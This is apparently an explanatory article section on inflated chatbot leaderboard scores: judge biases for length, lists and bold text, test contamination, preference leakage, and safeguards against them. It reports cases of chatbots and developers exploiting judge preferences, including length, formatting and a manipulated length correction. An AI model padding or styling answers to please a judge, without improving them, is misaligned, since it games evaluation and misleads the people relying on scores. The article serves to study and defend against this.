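Human preference has so far been the standard for deciding whether a gain is real, but Arena voters also respond to length and layout. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared preferred and rejected answers in about 50,000 Arena conversations and about 170,000 AlpacaEval comparisons judged by GPT-4.

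| Feature | Arena voters: preferred / rejected | GPT-4: preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 |
| Answers with bold text | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| Answers with lists | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% |
| Answers with emojis | 0.7% / 0.6% | 2.0% / 1.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both favour longer answers, bold text and lists, that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. The comparison is rough because the two datasets contain different prompts and models, and because better chatbots may use more formatting.

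A second test controlled for content. The researchers took 200 answers with each feature, removed the feature, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to choose between the two versions. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% of the time, and the one with lists 75.75% of the time. People didn't judge these pairs, so the results can't show how much of GPT-4 Turbo's preference they share.

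Some of this preference may be justified. A list can make instructions easier to follow, and a longer answer can contain more information. But length is not a sign of correctness. On the pairs that Frick and colleagues used, a rule that favoured longer answers was right only 46% of the time.

AlpacaFarm shows how much length can affect human votes. Crowd workers gave the 7-billion-parameter PPO chatbot a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT 52.9%. Dubois and colleagues think this is probably because they told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters. Without that limit, ChatGPT scored 89% on AlpacaEval, which uses slightly different simulated annotators, while the PPO chatbot scored 44%.

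Training can also exaggerate a preference that people really have. Adding lists is easier than finding better things to say, so a chatbot that earns a reward for lists may use them everywhere, including in a polite email. A small bias in the data is enough to cause this exaggeration. When Zhang and colleagues added biased examples equal to 0.7% of a reward model's training data, the model's preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%.

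Whether learning a judge's preference, such as one for lists, counts as an improvement depends on the developer's goal. A chatbot that uses more lists may be better if the goal is to win Arena votes. But for a developer who wants correct accounting advice, those votes are only another proxy, and a financial professional's opinion is better evidence.

### Testing a gain with outside evaluators

A gain is real to the extent that it survives under evaluators who had no part in training or selection. Let $J$ be the judge behind the training or selection and $E$ an outside evaluator whose opinion matters for the chatbot's purpose. On fresh prompts $D$, with the same baseline throughout, the share of the gain that survives is

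$$\frac{S_E^{\text{after}}(D) - S_E^{\text{before}}(D)}{S_J^{\text{after}}(D) - S_J^{\text{before}}(D)}$$

If the judge's score rises from 40 to 60 and the outside evaluator's rises from 40 to 52, the share of the judge's gain that also appears in the outside evaluator's score is 12/20, or 60%. For AlpacaFarm's chatbot with simulated labels, that share was about zero.

To show that an improvement is real, a test needs a new evaluator as well as new prompts. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from an answer key, even though the model's accuracy fell when it trained with the judge alone.

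The outside evaluator also has to be competent. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), four judges compared writing by human experts with writing by a language model, Muse Spark 1.1. The weakest judge, Qwen3.5-27B, preferred the model's stories and encyclopedia articles, while the three stronger judges preferred the experts'. A noisy evaluator can instead hide a real gain.

An evaluator is also no longer independent once a developer uses its scores to choose between versions. If Meng and colleagues had entered twenty versions in the Arena and released the one with the most votes, they would have needed a new group of people to measure the gain.

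## Which tests and safeguards work against which leak?

A leaderboard publishes one score per model, so finding out which leak inflated it requires at least one more. Rescoring the model on different prompts with the same judge isolates contamination. Using a different judge or human raters on the original prompts can expose objective leakage, though either test can mislead.

### New prompts, same judge

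The test for contamination needs fresh prompts from the same source as the public ones, and a control model to check whether the new prompts are harder. It needs no human votes, so it takes little more than a few extra runs of the benchmark.

Altered prompts that expose contamination are harder to write for a chatbot benchmark than for a coding one. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes high scores that dropped sharply after slight changes to a task's requirements or starting code. A memorised program stops working when the requirements change, but a memorised email declining an invitation still works when the prompt becomes "write a courteous note turning down an invitation". If the new prompts only reword the old ones, a contaminated model can keep its advantage and pass the contamination test.

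The size of the public set limits the test's precision, because more fresh prompts make only the score on fresh prompts more precise. With AlpacaEval's 805 public prompts, a difference of 3 points could be due to chance however many fresh prompts the developer adds. Running a control model on the same prompts helps somewhat, because prompts that suit the baseline tend to lower both models' scores.

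*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that some base models (models without chat training) reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers absent from their input. This is strong, direct evidence that the models were trained on the test, but it doesn't measure how much this training raised their scores.

### New judge, same prompts

*ProactBench* (2026), a benchmark for help that goes beyond what the user asked for, includes a judge swap in which only the judge changed. Two judges from other model families regraded seven models' answers in 50 dialogues, using the same grading criteria and judging instructions. GPT-5.5 ranked first overall with the original judge, GPT-5.4, but Qwen3.5-397B ranked first with both of the others. In the Recovery category, GPT-5.5 ranked first with all three judges.

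The Recovery result is therefore more credible than GPT-5.5's overall lead. The swap doesn't show that Qwen's model is better overall, because the two new judges could share a preference that people don't have.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how far to trust this kind of check. Five judges compared answers from nine chatbots in 4,000 Arena conversations that already had human votes. Han and Kim preregistered their hypotheses but dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results. They counted how often each judge reached the same conclusion as the voters on the 23 pairs of chatbots where voters significantly preferred one of the two.

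| Judge | Pairs ordered differently from voters, of 36 | Correct conclusions, of those reached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 7 of 14 |
| Majority of the five | 4 | 20 of 21 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite come from different companies, and they agreed on all 23 pairs. They were wrong about the same one, so checking either against the other would never have exposed the mistake. Haiku and GPT-6 Luna reached the same conclusion on only eight pairs, seven of them correctly. That check filtered out most of Luna's errors, but it left 15 of the 23 comparisons without any conclusion. (Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results.)

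Without human votes, a developer can't tell which of these situations applies. If judges disagree, at least one of them departs from human opinion, but their agreement is only weak evidence that they match it. That evidence is weakest when a model has learned to exploit a weakness many judges share. For example, Liu and colleagues' chatbot, which had learned to get high scores from an imitator of one OpenAI model, also got high scores from another OpenAI model.

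A more capable substitute judge doesn't necessarily agree with people more. Sonnet and Opus agreed with Arena voters less than the cheaper Haiku did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may weigh correctness more heavily than presentation, but they didn't test this.

### Human votes as the reference

Human votes measure the judge gap directly if the voters are the people whose preferences the judge stands for. AlpacaEval's makers paid $300 per thousand comparisons. At that rate, getting one verdict on each of 805 fresh prompts for both a tuned model and a control would cost about $480. The estimate of objective leakage combines four scores. If their errors are independent and each score has a standard error of 1.7 points, the estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points. That is precise enough to detect the 8 points of leakage in the earlier invented example, but not a leak of 3 or 4 points.

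Finding out which of two models people prefer takes fewer votes. Han and Kim estimated how many votes would identify the preferred model at least 95% of the time on the 23 pairs where Arena voters favoured one model by at least 60 to 40. Twenty-five votes were enough for 15 pairs, 50 for another seven, and 100 for the last. Extra verdicts from a poorly matched judge did not replace human votes. With up to 100 verdicts per pair, the most tested, Sonnet failed to recover the voters' preference on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

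Individual votes are noisy. Han and Kim cite an analysis by the Arena's team in which twelve judges compared answers in 1,460 conversations. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The judges may share a bias, or many voters may have chosen carelessly, and one vote per conversation isn't enough to tell which. Averaging over many conversations removes the effect of careless votes, but not of a bias the judges share.

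### What each safeguard reduces

| Safeguard | Test-set contamination | Objective leakage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap filtering | Reduces it | No effect | Misses paraphrases |
| Fresh prompts | Reduce it | No effect | Need regular replacement |
| Private prompts | Reduce it | No effect | Outsiders can't check the scores |
| Judge unrelated to the teacher | Little effect | Reduces it | Relations are often unknown |
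| Panel of judges | Little effect | Reduces it somewhat | Judges share errors |
| Length and style adjustment | No effect | Reduces known biases | Misses everything else |
| Calibration to human votes | No effect | Reduces it | Needs votes on similar answers |
| Reference answers checked by people | No effect | Reduce errors about correctness | Slow to write |
| Disclosure of teachers and reward models | Indirect help | Indirect help | Depends on developers |

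Overlap filtering also has to happen before training, so a leaderboard's operators can't do it for the models they rank. They can use fresh or private prompts, but neither changes what the judge rewards.

### Why private prompts do not stop objective leakage

Some companies now test chatbots on prompts they never publish and have their own experts grade the answers. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) points out that several of these companies also sell training data. Its main example is Scale AI, which has listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its private leaderboard, SEAL.

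Suppose a company's annotators write training answers for a client, and the client's chatbot learns their tone and their idea of a good answer. The same annotators, or colleagues trained the same way, then grade the chatbot's answers to secret prompts. They will probably rate those answers highly, even if everyone acts honestly and no prompt leaves the company. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't prevent this, because the chatbot learned the annotators' preferences from the training answers.

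Bansal and Maini simulated this with language models in place of the annotators. GPT-4o stood for the experts of one company and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for those of another. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and Bansal and Maini trained a separate copy of the same Mistral model on each set of answers. Both evaluators then compared how the two trained copies answered AlpacaEval's 805 prompts.

| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-4o's student | Preferred Claude's student |
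|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.1% | 60.9% |

Changing the evaluator shifted the result by 11.6 percentage points. GPT-4o rated its own student 7 Elo points ahead, while Claude rated the same student 81 points behind. The training instructions came from a separate dataset, and the companies in the simulation shared no test questions with their clients.

The simulation is another measurement of preference leakage between language models. Human annotators differ from one another more than repeated runs of one model do, so the effect of a real annotation team could be smaller. Bansal and Maini say they don't see the effect in SEAL's current rankings, but their argument about the route doesn't depend on the size of the effect. A further drawback of a private test is that nobody outside the company can rerun it with another judge.

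Arena has shown that training on an evaluator's own preference data can move a model up its leaderboard. In October 2026, Arena described a way to train image generators on 5 million of its votes, which lifted FLUX.2-dev to second place on its live image leaderboard. Real voters produced that ranking, so the model did get better at pleasing Arena voters. It is unclear whether the gain extends to other people, and Bansal and Maini raise the same question about private annotators.

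### A judge unrelated to the teacher

If a chatbot was trained on GPT-4o's answers, the obvious remedy is to use a judge from another model family. In the preference leakage experiments, even switching to an older judge from the teacher model's own family lowered the leakage score from 23.6% to 2.8%, though part of that drop may have occurred because the older model is a weaker judge.

A judge from a different company isn't necessarily neutral. According to Han and Kim, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna overrated Anthropic's models by 24.5 percentage points compared with Arena voters. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 overrated them by 10.1 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 underrated them by 10.4. Choosing GPT-6 Luna to avoid favouritism towards Anthropic would therefore have increased it.

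Choosing the judge after training ends also helps, because the developer then can't select model versions that score well with that judge. Benchmarks such as Arena-Hard instead have a publicly known default judge, which makes their scores easier to reproduce.

### Panels of judges

A panel replaces one judge with several and combines their verdicts. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. The panel was also less biased towards its members' own models and cost less than a seventh as much. In *Decentralized Arena*, Yin, Zhou and colleagues had many models judge one another and reached a correlation of up to 97% with human judgments over 66 models.

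How much a panel of judges reduces the effect of objective leakage depends on how independent the judges are. Suppose one of three judges taught the tuned model and inflates its win rate by 9 points, while the other two don't inflate it. Averaging the three win rates reduces the inflation to 3 points. If all three judges favor the model equally, the average is still inflated by 9 points.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this kind of dependence for nine judges from seven families. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided, for example, whether the second follows from the first, and 100 people had labelled every item. If $k$ judges have errors with an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, they are worth about

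$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391 on the main dataset, so nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, the best single judge 71.8%, and a simulated panel with independent errors about 94%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated panels, even when they used the correct answers. A test on pairs of chatbot answers also gave about two effective votes.

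Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 judges on the same three tasks and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also compared the panel's votes with the spread of opinion among the human annotators, and found that the 32 judges matched it about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would.

Choosing a panel's judges for their differences helps a little. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two of them with judges that made less similar errors. A measure of the panel's diversity rose by between 25% and 56%, and its accuracy rose by between 0.1 and 1.1 percentage points. The new judges ranked between 15th and 32nd in individual accuracy. A benchmark's makers would need human labels to find such replacements.

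Unlike these sentence tasks, writing an email to decline an invitation has no majority answer, but Han and Kim's results with Arena votes were similar. The majority vote of their five judges ranked the chatbots better than three of the judges did alone and worse than the other two. A panel therefore protects well against accidentally choosing the worst judge, but only human votes could have identified the best one.

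### How length control works

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate targets one known bias. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference for model $m$ over baseline $b$ on prompt $x$:

$$q = \text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\text{len}(z_m) - \text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

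The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The model term is the general advantage of one model over the other. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, divided by its standard deviation. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some prompts than at others.

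After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining predictions over the 805 prompts:

$$\text{winrate}^{LC}(m,b) = \frac{100}{805}\sum_{x} \text{logistic}\left((\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x + \theta_m - \theta_b\right)$$

Suppose the instruction term for a prompt is zero, the model term is −0.4 and the length coefficient $\phi$ is 1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted preference is logistic(0.36), or 59%. Removing the length term lowers the preference to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the model was winning because of length. Making its answer another standard deviation longer would have raised the uncorrected figure by only 5 points, to 64%.

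The corrected score keeps the symmetry of the plain win rate, so the baseline still scores 50% against itself. Dubois and colleagues estimate each prompt's difficulty once, using all the models, and fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a model doesn't change the existing scores.

### What length control changed

Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could change the score by prompting several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

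| Model | Plain win rate, concise to verbose | Length-controlled win rate, concise to verbose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% to 12.8% | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The correction shrank GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41.4 points to 9.7 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. It did much less for the others. Claude 2.1 still scored 12.1 points higher in the verbose version than in the concise one, down from 15.2, and the range for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues report that the average variation fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to each model's score, and the correction raised most of these scores. Some of the remaining difference may be legitimate, because a request for detail can produce more information as well as more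 words.

The rise in rank correlation with the Arena, from 0.94 to 0.98, has a p-value of 0.07, so chance remains a possible explanation.

Three openly tuned models each fell eight ranks on the leaderboard: Snorkel's and Contextual AI's versions of Mistral, and a version of Yi-34B. Their answers were 7% to 28% longer than the baseline's on average, and all three have PairRM, an open reward model, in their names. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 ranks. Dubois and colleagues consider these changes consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for length.

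### Length control removes only the biases that someone has named

The regression divides the judge's preference among the features that its designers chose, and none of these measures confidence. If a judge likes confident openings and a chatbot has learned to write them, most of the effect goes into the model term, $\theta_m$, and is counted as quality. Two chatbots whose answers have the same length get no length correction, however much one of them imitates the judge.

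Dubois and colleagues say that their method can handle other biases if someone adds them as features. Lists and bold text are easy to count, but a teacher's phrasing is harder to measure. The small classifier could usually identify a student's teacher, and Li and colleagues propose that a detector of this kind could help correct biased verdicts, but they haven't tested it.

Developers can also game a correction. A developer could cut nearly every answer to a few characters and leave intact only those that are about as long as the baseline's and much better. A simple regression then attributes the short answers' losses to their length and predicts a high win rate for answers of normal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the plain win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the manipulated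 score to 12.2% and hardly affected entries that weren't manipulated. The constant answer from Zheng and colleagues scored highly despite the correction, because its trick had little to do with length.

### Which remedies reduce preference leakage?

Li and colleagues compared five ways to make a judge fairer, using pairs of answers with human labels. The pairs involved GPT-4 and older open models that had learned from GPT models, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Their measure, error bias, is the rate at which the judge wrongly chooses the answer from the model it might favour, minus the rate at which it wrongly rejects that model's answer. For example, if the judge wrongly chooses that model's answer in 40 of 100 pairs where people preferred the other answer, and wrongly rejects it in 22 of 100 pairs where people preferred it, the error bias is 18 points. A judge that makes both mistakes equally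 often has an error bias of zero.

| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the text before judging | 18.7 |
| One overall correction | 20.7 |
| Correction fitted to similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Neither the warning nor paraphrasing helped. The warning may have failed because judges don't recognise their students' answers and so can't correct for the relationship. Paraphrasing had nearly halved the preference leakage score in another of the researchers' experiments, but it may have done so by making two judges agree more with each other without making either agree more with people.

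The successful method, contextual calibration, estimates the bias on a held-out set of similar comparisons and subtracts it from new verdicts. The single overall correction did worse than no correction, which suggests that the bias varies a lot between kinds of comparison.

The comparison is preliminary. Li and colleagues give no margins of error, so differences of a point or less mean little. They also describe the pairs inconsistently. In the main text, one answer in each pair comes from a student of GPT-4, but in the appendix, one comes from GPT-4 itself and the other from a student. If the appendix is correct, the experiment at least partly measured ordinary self-preference. The method also requires human labels on comparisons like the ones it corrects, which a benchmark's makers may not have for a newly tuned chatbot.

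### A judge trained on human votes

Benchmark makers can also train the judge on human votes. In 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before people have voted on it. A reward model trained on millions of Arena votes compares the new model's answers with existing answers on prompts from live use. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough human votes arrive.

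To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and applied it to models released later. The rank correlation with human votes exceeded 0.98. In direct comparisons of more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the better model over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 rating points. Arena also reports that its reward model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than LLM judges such as GPT-5.

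This design works against both leaks. Prompts from live use make memorised answers less useful, and training the reward model on human votes should narrow the judge gap. But the reward model is still a proxy, and Arena reports no test of it on chatbots that had been optimised against it. If a developer did optimise a chatbot this way, protection would have to come from the later human votes.

### Reference answers written by people

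A judge model is less likely to favor a wrong answer when it is given the right one. Krumdick and colleagues asked judge models which of two chatbot answers was correct, with and without a reference answer. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with human experts, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Reference | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it couldn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
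| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Human references helped most on questions the judge could not answer correctly itself. On those questions, using GPT-4o's own answer as the reference was worse than using none, because the judge then compared responses with a wrong answer. A much smaller judge, Qwen 2.5 7B, could outperform GPT-4o when it had human references and GPT-4o had none.

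A reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average agreement with experts was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong ones. So people can check a model's answers instead of writing every reference. However, Krumdick and colleagues found that judges favoured their own answers more when given those answers as references, while human references reduced the gap between how judges treated their own and others' answers.

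Good references take a long time to write. Each question and answer in the financial part of the benchmark took about an hour to write, edit and verify. At that rate, references for AlpacaEval's 805 prompts would take about 20 weeks of full-time work. Many of those prompts also have no single correct answer. A reference email declining an invitation would show the judge one good reply, but others could be just as good. References therefore protect much better against a chatbot that has learned to sound right than against one that has learned the judge's favourite tone. If the makers publish the references, those can leak too.

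### Disclosure of teachers and reward models

Several other safeguards depend on disclosure, though it removes neither leak by itself. A leaderboard's operators can't choose a judge unrelated to the teacher unless they know which model was the teacher. The useful facts to disclose are which models wrote or labelled the training data, which reward model or judge supplied the training signal, and which scores the developer used to choose the released version. A list of training datasets isn't enough, because preferences can pass from a teacher to a student and then to the student's own student.

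Bansal and Maini also propose a "Financial Incentive Statement" that lists an evaluator's business relations with the companies it ranks, and they mention the barriers that financial firms maintain between divisions with conflicting interests. Readers could learn about a shared pool of annotators from such a statement, but a barrier would help only if different people wrote the training answers and graded the test.

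The lack of disclosure already limits research on real leaderboards. Li and colleagues explain that few teacher-student pairs are publicly documented and that most leaderboards lack the information needed for controlled comparisons. Their estimate of preference leakage on the AlpacaEval leaderboard therefore rests on only three Vicuna models.
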